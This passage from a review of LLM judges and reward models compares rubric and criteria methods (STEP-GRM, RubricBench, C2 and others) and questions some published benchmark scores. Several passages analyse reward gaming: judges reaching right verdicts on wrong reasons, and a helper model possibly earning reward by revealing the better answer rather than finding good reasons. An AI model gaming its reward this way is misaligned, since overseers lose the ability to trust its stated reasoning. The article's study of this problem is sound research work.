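| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The navigation figures are for individual steps, not whole routes.)

Neither task behind this striking contrast involves judging. Both have answers that a program can check, and the prompt states the new rule, so the model only has to follow it. A judge that writes its own criteria has to work out the rule itself. The model also needed the supervised stage to produce answers in a usable format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation of RL's advantage in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples.

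The evidence for reweighting comes mostly from giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement usually improved pass@1, but that the original model caught up or moved ahead when k was large. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves in training gives reinforcement no successful reasoning to strengthen.

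Several papers from 2026 support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares how much base models and their trained versions gain from extra computation on tasks where a model acts over many steps. It reports a downside to training even when the reinforcement covered a single domain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that distillation from a stronger teacher expands the set of problems a model can solve, which fits the idea that new criteria are more likely to come from a teacher.

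Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a small share of tokens can account for most of the gain from reinforcement. Reinforcement raised a model's accuracy on competition math from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's next token only where the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% by itself.

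A judge's criteria could be decisions of this sort, since they come early in its evaluation and can steer the rest. A few changed words in the rubric might then account for a large gain in accuracy, even if the original judge could have written all of those words.

Abdulsalam and colleagues have the best evidence that reinforcement can teach a model something new. They trained a small model on single steps in an invented language of letters, in which "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into shortcuts that its earlier training had never shown, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

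The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement, it rarely solved problems at four levels of difficulty, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each level. It also used a shortcut that the training had neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

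A judge could conceivably combine criteria in the same way. If it can already check whether a note contains advice and whether the user asked for any, it has little more to learn to apply the criterion "gives no unasked-for advice". But being able to make the separate checks may not be enough. In the letter language, the shortcuts emerged only if the original training had included the single steps in long chains.

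Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this more directly with two operations on five-digit numbers. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly without seeing them combined. Reinforcement on combined problems did not improve two of the models, but it raised the accuracy of the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0% to 47.6%. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement, which was apparently enough for it to improve. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had not improved, adding 100 supervised examples of combined problems raised accuracy to 6.4%, and reinforcement then raised it to 45.2%.

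By late 2026, the dispute was largely about what the model could do before reinforcement. Qu argues that we can't say whether reinforcement creates new abilities without knowing this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise traces many of the conflicting results to how well the original model suited the task. Reinforcement makes success more common when a model sometimes succeeds, and with enough training it can combine the model's existing skills into procedures the model almost never used. It can't do this if the model never succeeds, because there are no successes to reinforce.

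Judges almost never face that last situation, because even guessing produces the right verdict half the time. But this also means a judge can earn rewards without ever finding the right criterion. Pass@k can't show whether reinforcement taught a judge anything new, because nearly any judge will pick the right answer at least once in 64 attempts at a pair. Researchers have to look at the criteria themselves.

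### How STEP-GRM supervises the criteria

Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this with their judge, STEP-GRM, which they designed to reduce post-hoc rationalization.

For each pair of responses, STEP-GRM writes a list of criteria and labels each one a hard rule or a principle. It also marks whether each criterion alone favors Response A, favors Response B or is neutral, then makes an overall choice. To create training data, the researchers collected about 109,000 preference pairs and had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, write an evaluation in this format for each. They kept only the evaluations that reached the right verdict. They first trained the judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to imitate 20,000 of these evaluations.

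For reinforcement, the researchers had the supervised judge evaluate each remaining pair eight times and kept only the pairs it got right two to six times. They sampled 5,000 pairs and trained for 500 steps with 16 pairs per step, which produced 8,000 groups of eight evaluations. A criterion that appeared in 1% of evaluations would be present in about 620 of those groups, while one that appeared in 0.01% would be present in about 6.

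They added two kinds of supervision to the outcome reward. One is a frozen probe, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the request, both answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer that criterion favors, if either. The probe doesn't see the judge's other criteria or its verdict, so it can't just agree with the judge's overall choice. It also stays the same throughout reinforcement. The judge's reward is

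R = R_outcome + R_criteria + 0.2 R_format

where R_criteria is the share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree.

In the earlier rubric for Dana's note, Reply B fails only the criterion about advice, and both replies meet the other three. Suppose a judge picks Reply A and marks all four criteria in Reply A's favor. If the probe marks those three as ties, the judge agrees with the probe on one criterion in four and earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.45. A judge that also picks Reply A but marks the ties correctly earns 2.2. With only the outcome and format rewards, both judges would earn 1.2.

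But the probe doesn't check whether a criterion is worth including. "The note is in English" would be a tie, and a judge that marked it neutral would get full credit.

The other addition, reference-rubric guidance, is meant to improve the choice of criteria. The judge writes its evaluation without help. Then the same model rereads that evaluation with a high-quality reference rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the rubric changes the probability of each token:

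Δ = log p(token with reference) − log p(token without reference)

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−5Δ))

If the reference doubles a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight is about 0.97, and training strengthens that token. If the reference halves the probability, the weight is about 0.03, and training barely strengthens it. After training, the judge needs neither the reference rubric nor the probe.

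Even this method works only on text that the judge has already written. It can signal which of the judge's criteria resemble the reference, but it can't directly add a criterion that the judge never samples.

### What happened to the criteria

To test the judges, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used part of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. They measured how well each judge's criteria matched the reasons people gave and, where a criterion did match, whether the judge applied it correctly:

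| Training | Right verdict | Match with human criteria | Right on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without reference guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

With reinforcement on outcomes alone, the judge chose the right answer more often, but its stated criteria moved further from people's reasons. It also became less accurate on the criteria it shared with people. During training without the probe's reward, its agreement with the probe fell sharply while its outcome reward kept rising.

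The full method improved all three measures, but this isn't evidence that reinforcement discovers criteria. Without reference guidance, reinforcement lowered the match with human criteria to 28.76. The reference rubrics therefore seem necessary for the improvement, and they apparently came from the same large model that wrote the supervised examples. STEP-GRM learned better criteria because it received more information from a teacher during reinforcement.

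The probe's usefulness also depended on the teacher. On *RewardBench* and RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.7 with the full method and 78.6 without the probe's reward. When the researchers replaced the probe with a plain Qwen3-4B that hadn't trained on the teacher's evaluations, the average was 78.5, so an untrained probe was no better than none. A plain model eight times as large reached only 78.9. (The supervised judge scored 77.6 and outcome-only reinforcement 78.3.)

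Wang and colleagues found the same decline in separate work. They split people's explanations in HelpSteer3 into individual reasons and calculated the share that a judge also gave. Outcome-only reinforcement lowered this share from 25.05% to 21.08%. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, it fell from 23.85% to 16.77%.

When the judge was also rewarded for giving people's reasons, the share rose to 37.18% on HelpSteer3 but only to 25.26% on creative writing. The judge learned a good deal about people's reasons in one dataset, but little of it carried over to a new kind of task.

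Both tests treat the human explanations as complete, so a valid criterion that people didn't mention counts as a miss. A judge that had gone beyond its supervised data could therefore score worse for it. For example, if people gave four reasons for preferring an answer, a judge that lists three of them scores 75%, while a judge that lists two of them and three excellent new ones scores 50%.

The judges probably didn't just swap familiar criteria for good new ones. If they had, they should still have applied the familiar ones correctly, but STEP-GRM's outcome-only version got worse at this too. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% before reinforcement to 61.97% after outcome-only reinforcement. Reasons about style alone and claims too vague to check also became more common. So reinforcement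 did change what the judge wrote, but much of the change was for the worse.

A language model did the matching in both studies. STEP-GRM used Qwen3.5-Plus, which is from the same family as the teacher and may have matched criteria more easily when they were phrased like the teacher's. That would favor the supervised model and the full method over outcome-only reinforcement. Wang and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because their judge's match fell from its level before any training on the teacher's criteria.

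### No direct count

No published study appears to have compared a judge's criteria before and after reinforcement, removed any that matched criteria in the supervised data, and counted how many of the rest were valid. The evidence is therefore indirect for all four meanings of "new".

J1 comes closest to showing this in one respect, because it had no supervised examples of judging. Every criterion it wrote was therefore trivially missing from its supervised data. But the Llama models it was built on were surely pretrained on many reviews and marking schemes, so the criteria may not have been new to the model.

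In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), one model trains against a rubric while another compares its answers with those of a baseline and proposes criteria that the rubric lacks, including ones that would catch attempts to game it. The method groups the new criteria by theme and removes duplicates. This work suggests that an existing rubric can lack useful criteria and that a language model can find them by comparing answers. But the model that proposes the criteria is following a prompt, and reinforcement didn't teach it to propose them.

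## Are the judge's criteria sound, and do they decide its verdict?

A judge's criteria have to be sound, whether or not they are new, and the judge has to use them. If a judge comparing replies to Dana's note writes "gives practical support", its criterion is unsound because it favors the wrong reply. If the judge writes "gives no unasked-for advice" but picks Reply A because it comes first, the criterion is sound but doesn't affect the verdict. Researchers can test whether criteria are sound by comparing them with people's, and whether the judge uses them by changing them and checking if the verdict changes.

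### Human rubrics against the model's own

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 hard pairs of answers from existing preference data. It kept a pair if the prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated, if judge models made reasoning mistakes about it, or if the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long or had neater formatting. Experts then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers.

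Each judge compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Two of these judges did worse than chance without a rubric, which isn't surprising because the worse answer often looks better. All seven judges did better when they wrote a rubric first, but most improved by less than 5 points. The human rubric added another 22 to 28 points, usually about 27. Since the judge and the answers stayed the same, the difference must come from the criteria.

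Models trained as judges didn't do better. Scalar reward models scored 47% to 50%, and generative ones 45% to 51%. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored lowest of the generative models, at 44.6%. Sun and colleagues later measured 48.6% for Rubric-ARM, so reinforcement learning on verdicts had not closed the gap for either system.

Poor rubrics mislead people too. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% of the time with Gemini's.

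Using more computation to write rubrics hardly improved accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it wrote, and revising its rubric changed its accuracy by less than a point. Adding human criteria did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric to 85.3% with eight.

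The researchers chose some of these pairs because judge models handled them badly, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

### What the models leave out

To compare the rubrics themselves, Zhang and colleagues had a language model match each generated criterion with the human ones. They calculated two figures:

rubric recall = human criteria that the model also wrote / all human criteria

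hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria

Suppose the human rubric for Dana's note has the four criteria from the earlier example: no unasked-for advice, plain words about the loss, a tone that suits two people who aren't close, and a length that fits on a card. A model writes five criteria: the note acknowledges the loss in plain words, fits on a card, is grammatical, sounds warm, and offers practical support. The model found two of the four human criteria, so its recall is 50%. Three of its five criteria match none of the human ones, so its hallucination rate is 60%.

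Across five ways of prompting a model for a rubric, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. The method with the highest recall started from general criteria that people had chosen.

The hallucination rate counts harmless criteria, such as "is grammatical", the same as ones that favor the wrong reply, such as "offers practical support". "Hallucination" is a harsh word for the harmless ones. The rate also penalizes long lists. Most human rubrics have four to six criteria, so a model that listed 15 criteria and matched each of five human ones once would still have a rate of 67%. When the researchers had another model rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones in the lowest category, which is for irrelevant or invented criteria.

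The missing criteria seem to matter more, especially those that the request only implies. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which nobody can answer without an interest rate. The human rubric therefore requires the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it rather than calculate from a guess. The model's rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right, so the judge prefers an answer that assumes a 3% rate to one that asks for the rate.

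Model-written rubrics also rarely require refusing harmful requests, which may be Rubric-ARM's problem too. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human-written ones.

### A bank of criteria learned from preferences

Sun and colleagues almost eliminated the accuracy gap with human rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with Support Vector Rubrics and 83.1% with human ones.

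Their bank holds about 1,000 criteria, drawn from 36,591 preference pairs. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts, and each criterion also gets an overall weight. The score for a pair of answers is

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

where αᵢ is how well criterion i suits the prompt, wᵢ is its overall weight, and zᵢ runs from −1.25 to 1.25 depending on which answer the judge prefers on that criterion. If F is positive, the first answer wins.

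After each of three rounds of training, the method looks for pairs that it got wrong or barely right. These are the "support pairs", named after the borderline examples that fix the boundary in a support vector machine, a classic method for sorting data into two classes. For the prompts in these pairs, a language model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred answer. The method then searches the support pairs and the new answers for criteria that the bank lacks.

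Asking what makes an answer good, instead of what separates two answers, lowered accuracy to 73.5%. Giving the six selected criteria equal weight, instead of their learned weights, lowered it more, to 64.3%. The criteria bank also worked with four judges that weren't used to build it, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

The bank's rubrics are as accurate as the human ones, but that doesn't show that they capture the criteria people use. The two sets led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs, only slightly less than the 28% or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

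Oddly, only 34 of the 45,693 selections on RubricBench were criteria specific to code, science or math, although nearly half the pairs are about those subjects. With only the highest-weighted criterion for each prompt, the judge was 81.5% accurate. Sun and colleagues suggest that a single point often decides which answer is better in hard pairs. Some criteria may also work because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. If the worse answer is often the longer one, a criterion such as "avoids unrequested expansion" will often identify the better answer, whatever the request. The bank was also trained on HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench, though the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test. Averaged over the parts of three other tests, the judge scored 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric.

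In one case where the bank fails, a user asks for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. One answer gives four suggestions, and the other gives the revised text. The suggestions win under the bank's criteria because of their clear bullet points. The bank lacks the human rubric's requirement that the answer return a revised introduction, not an analysis of it.

### Do the judge's reasons match people's?

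Comparing rubrics requires a human-written rubric for each prompt, but preference data more often comes with comments on the two answers or no explanation. *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* therefore compare the reasons in a judge's evaluation with reference reasons.

Lai and colleagues measure what they call spurious correctness, the share of a judge's right verdicts that rest on the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro reads a reference explanation, identifies the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge named them. A judge that chose the right answer for its tone fails if the deciding factor in the reference was a calculation error in the other answer. A vague reason, such as "more detailed", fails too. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right.

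On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B had these results before and after training:

| Training | Right verdict | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

R-Align gives a reward only if the verdict and the reasons are both right. The decline under a verdict-only reward fits the result for STEP-GRM's outcome-only version, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on HelpSteer3, with spurious correctness falling from 45.8% to 44.6%.

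The references are a weakness of this test. For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote them by combining comments from several people. For the other two datasets, it was given only which answer was better and had to explain why, so those references are themselves post-hoc rationalizations. Gemini also did the grading and scored best, with only 5.6% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, perhaps partly because it was grading reasoning like its own. People agreed closely with its grading, but they checked only 53 cases.

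Wang and colleagues give judges partial credit by measuring the share of people's reasons that a judge also gave, which they call rationale consistency. For each pair, people gave three to seven reasons and the judge listed its five most important ones. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad statement can't earn credit several times. The best of 19 models scored only around 40%.

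They then trained a judge with a reward that is zero if the verdict is wrong and otherwise depends on its reasons and their order. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, second and fourth match. At each match, the reward counts what share of the list so far was correct, then divides the total by the number of human reasons:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69

If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the reward would be only 0.36. This encourages the judge to put the most important reasons first instead of listing every possible reason. Improving the reasons doesn't have to make the verdicts less accurate. A 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6 on two tests of verdicts when trained with this reward, and 80.3 when trained with a reward for the verdict alone.

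### Using a few critiques to train on many labels

Wang and colleagues' reward needs a human explanation for every training pair, and few datasets include these explanations. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small number of human critiques to try to learn what a good critique should mention, then apply this to pairs that have only a label. Their training set has 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 without.

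During training, a helper called MetaCritic reads the request and both answers and writes key points that a critique of them should cover. A second part of MetaCritic checks the judge's critique and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five key points and omits the other two scores 6/8 = 0.75. If it gets those two wrong instead, it scores 6/10 = 0.60, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge receives a bonus for a high score only if its verdict is right.

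MetaCritic also helps when every sampled evaluation of a pair is wrong, which normally gives GRPO no training signal. In that case, the judge revises one evaluation after seeing the key points and its own omissions and mistakes, but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, training treats the revision like any other sampled evaluation. The judge can thus learn from reasons that MetaCritic supplied and that it might never have found through its own exploration.

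The part that writes key points first learns to imitate rubrics that a stronger model derived from the human critiques, then trains further with reinforcement learning. On pairs with critiques, its reward is larger if its key points rank the judge's evaluations in the same order as the human-derived rubric does. On the other pairs, its reward is larger if evaluations with the right verdict score higher than those with the wrong one.

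The method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven tests of reward models from 62.9 to 69.2, and Gemma-3-12B's from 63.1 to 70.3. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone reached 65.9 and 67.4. The method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which also extends human critiques to pairs without explanations but reduces the critiques to a single score, reached 66.3 and 67.2.

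Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the Gemma version:

| Version | Average of seven tests | Right verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No revision of failed evaluations | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| No bonus for covering key points | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| Key points used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |
| No reinforcement for the part that writes key points | 66.7 | 23.0% |

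The last row is some of the best evidence that reinforcement can improve criteria beyond what imitation taught. When the key-point writer learned only by imitation, the judge did no better than with a reward for the verdict alone. Training the key-point writer with reinforcement too added 3.6 points.

MetaCritic could, however, earn its reward without finding a good reason. It sees both answers, so it could write key points that only reveal which one is better, and evaluations with the right verdict would then match them. GPT-5.5 judged the key points correct more often after reinforcement, which suggests that reinforcement did more than teach MetaCritic to reveal the better answer. Other models also improved their answers more when they revised them with this judge's critiques than with its competitors', so its critiques seem to contain useful information.

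### Do the criteria change the verdict?

A judge could give every reason that people give and still have chosen its answer on other grounds. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this kind of influence by measuring how much a rubric changes a judge's confidence in the right answer:

Δ = P(right answer, with the rubric) − P(right answer, without it)

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter judges on verdicts, then gave them rubrics that the same base models had written. The test pairs were difficult because the worse answer had the more attractive style. If a rubric raises a judge's confidence in Reply A from 60% to 75%, the change in confidence, Δ, is +0.15.

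Most shifts were close to zero. Either the judges were ignoring the rubrics, or the rubrics contained little that could change their minds. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair, had GPT-5 rate them, and selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one. These were the judges' accuracies:

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
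|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

So the judges responded to rubrics, and the usual rubric had little effect because it wasn't very informative. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the criteria. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, and the model that wrote them apparently saw both answers. A rubric with poor criteria could have received a high rating and raised accuracy by hinting at the right verdict.

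C2 uses these shifts as training data. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers compute a margin for each rubric, which is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer. A rubric is helpful if its margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric, and misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one.

Suppose the judge gives Reply A a 60% chance without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric about unasked-for advice raises the chance to 90%, a margin of 2.20, so the rubric is helpful. A rubric about practical support lowers the chance to 20%, a margin of −1.39, so that rubric is misleading. A rubric that lowers the chance to 55% is neither helpful nor misleading.

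The rubric generator trains with direct preference optimization on the most helpful and most misleading rubric for each pair. The judge trains with GRPO to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before it gives a verdict. In use, it discards any rubric it classifies as misleading and judges the pair again without one.

With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average on four tests from 74.7 to 78.5, about the same as using rubrics from a model four times as large (78.4). Learning to reject rubrics helped more than learning to write them. On three of the tests, C2's average fell from 83.5 to 82.0 when its generator was replaced with the untrained one, and to 81.2 when its judge was replaced with one that couldn't reject rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad rubrics from 10% to 90%, C2's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while the ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%.

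Other tests find judges that don't change their marks when they should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed either the criterion or the answer. If "gives no unasked-for advice" becomes "gives unasked-for advice", a judge that applies the criterion should reverse its mark, but judges often didn't. The researchers could also partly predict the marks from the rubric's text without looking at the answers. This doesn't by itself show that the judges are faulty, because modern language models almost always meet some criteria, such as correct grammar.

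*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the scale instead, so that a low number means a good answer. A judge that follows the descriptions should still prefer the same answers. All seven judges failed to some extent, even after the researchers allowed for how much each judge varies across repeated evaluations.

Judges sometimes check a criterion and then disregard it in their verdict. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Judges also make mistakes when checking individual criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found "substantial noise" when leading models checked detailed criteria for research reports and coding tasks.

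### Why unsound criteria and unused criteria need different remedies

Making a judge follow its criteria more closely helps only if the criteria are sound. Suppose a judge writes the criterion "gives practical support" for Dana's note, but ignores that criterion and picks Reply A. Training the judge to follow its rubric would make it pick Reply B. Ignoring a bad rubric can be useful, so C2 teaches its judge to do this.

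Better criteria don't help if they don't affect the judge's verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for giving the same reasons as people, its verdicts began to contradict the reasons it gave, so they had to reward the verdict as well. Even then, a judge could receive the full reward by choosing the right answer on other grounds and listing the right reasons beside it. STEP-GRM's probe has a similar limit, because it checks the judge's mark on each criterion but not whether those marks decided the verdict.

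Fixing unsound criteria requires better information about what matters, such as human critiques or comparisons between good and bad answers. C2's labels provide only some of this, because C2 labels a rubric helpful if it moves the judge toward the right answer. An unsound criterion such as "the note mentions work" could therefore qualify.

The surest way to give criteria influence is to calculate the verdict from them, as Support Vector Rubrics does with its weighted sum. Anyone can then see how much each criterion contributed, but the judge can no longer make up for a missing criterion. In the savings example, a verdict calculated from the model's rubric would have to favor the answer with the invented interest rate, even if the judge could tell that the rate was a guess. C2's judge could reject that rubric and might then choose correctly, but people would have no written criteria to check.

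## Which judges are better at recognizing good writing?

A judge's choice of criteria should matter most in creative writing, because no program can check whether a poem is moving, and the qualities that suit a eulogy would ruin an advertisement. A judge that works out what each piece needs should therefore do better than one that applies the same standard to everything. In one widely quoted result, a rubric-writing judge reached 81.8% accuracy, while the alternatives barely exceeded 50%. This seems to confirm the prediction, but the 81.8% comes from a single model, and a second research group got a much lower score for the same model.

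### A test without the obvious mistakes

In most preference data, the worse answer contains an error or ignores an instruction, so a judge can score well without recognizing good writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts.

Two creative writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poetry and fantasy to slogans and cover letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. The poem has to start with how the refrigerator sounds, smells and looks, and should use devices such as personification. Twenty language models each wrote five texts for every request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of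 the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the request.

Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A text scored 3 if it was original and good enough to publish, 2 if it was competent but predictable, 1 if it was formulaic, and 0 if it was off-topic or fundamentally flawed. Two texts became a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts passed a check for other differences, such as a large gap in length.

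Pairs like these are hard for a judge with a rubric. Two poems about the refrigerator could both start with its rattle and both use personification, so criteria taken directly from the request wouldn't show which is better. The judge would need a criterion such as "the imagery is fresh", and would then have to decide which poem's imagery is fresher.

The preferred and rejected texts aren't perfectly matched. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792). A judge that favors long texts may have an advantage. Some rejected texts probably also have faults that aren't a matter of taste. At least half of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1 or lower, and the guidelines for a score of 1 include awkward word choice and even writing in the wrong language.

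### Where the 81.8% comes from

Ying and colleagues tested four scalar reward models, three versions of RM-R1 and 14 general-purpose language models. They told the general-purpose models to choose the better text based on creativity, style and emotional resonance, which is in effect a fixed rubric. Across both languages, the scalar models averaged 52.7% and the general-purpose models 53.9%, where guessing earns 50%. The averages hide large differences:

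| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | General-purpose | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | General-purpose | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | General-purpose | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Writes criteria | 56.8 | 50.3 |
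| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Writes criteria | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Writes criteria | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The 81.8% accuracy that the paper's abstract reports for generative reward models in general is the English score of one RM-R1 model. The three RM-R1 models averaged 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. In English, the 14-billion-parameter version did no better than RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model half its size, and the weakest version did worse than several general-purpose models with fixed criteria.

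The three RM-R1 models also differ in their training. The two weaker ones started from Qwen models that had already learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The best one started from an ordinary chat model and first learned to imitate rubrics written by Claude and o3. If its score is right, this supervised step may explain its advantage, as the RM-R1 researchers believe. But the comparison can't establish this, because the base models differ too.

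The score may be wrong. Xu and colleagues tested both 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark. The DeepSeek-based one scored 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%, but the other scored only 59.8%, 22 points below its original score. Its accuracy on fiction was 60.0%, where Ying and colleagues had reported 89.6%. Xu and colleagues apparently used the English pairs, since the scores they list for other models match the original English results. They were promoting a competing judge, but a bias against rivals wouldn't explain why only one of the two scores dropped.

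The order of the texts or a different prompt might explain part of the gap. On a test of instruction following, Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of this RM-R1 model changed by 12 points when they swapped the two answers. The original table may also contain an error, because the text of *Beyond Correctness* contradicts it in two places. The text gives the best Chinese score for a generative reward model as 64.5%, not 73.3%, and later gives 62.5% as the score of the best reward model across the two languages. With 59.8% in place of 81.8%, the model with distilled rubrics leads the similar-sized one without them by only 2.4 points.

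Another part of the table looks wrong. AceMath-7B, a scalar model for math, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one almost four times as large, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the 52.7% average for scalar models is uncertain. Describing scalar models as a group as no better than chance is also misleading, because RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%.

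Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much accuracy varies by genre, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures are for Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are consistent with a test set of only 11 pairs, so one model apparently got two right and another got nine. The English poetry scores are consistent with 25 pairs, and a judge that guesses on that many will often score 40% or 60%. Much of the variation could therefore be chance.

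### Imitation and reinforcement on the same pairs

Xu and colleagues used WritingPreferenceBench mainly to compare Rubric-RM, whose rubric generator and judge learned by imitation, with Rubric-ARM, which adds reinforcement for both. Neither had trained on this kind of data. These were their English scores:

| Genre | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Promotional writing | 58.5 | 63.1 |
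| Non-fiction | 57.9 | 65.8 |
| Fiction | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| Humor | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Poetry | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Scripts | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Role-playing | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Reported average | 60.3 | 63.2 |

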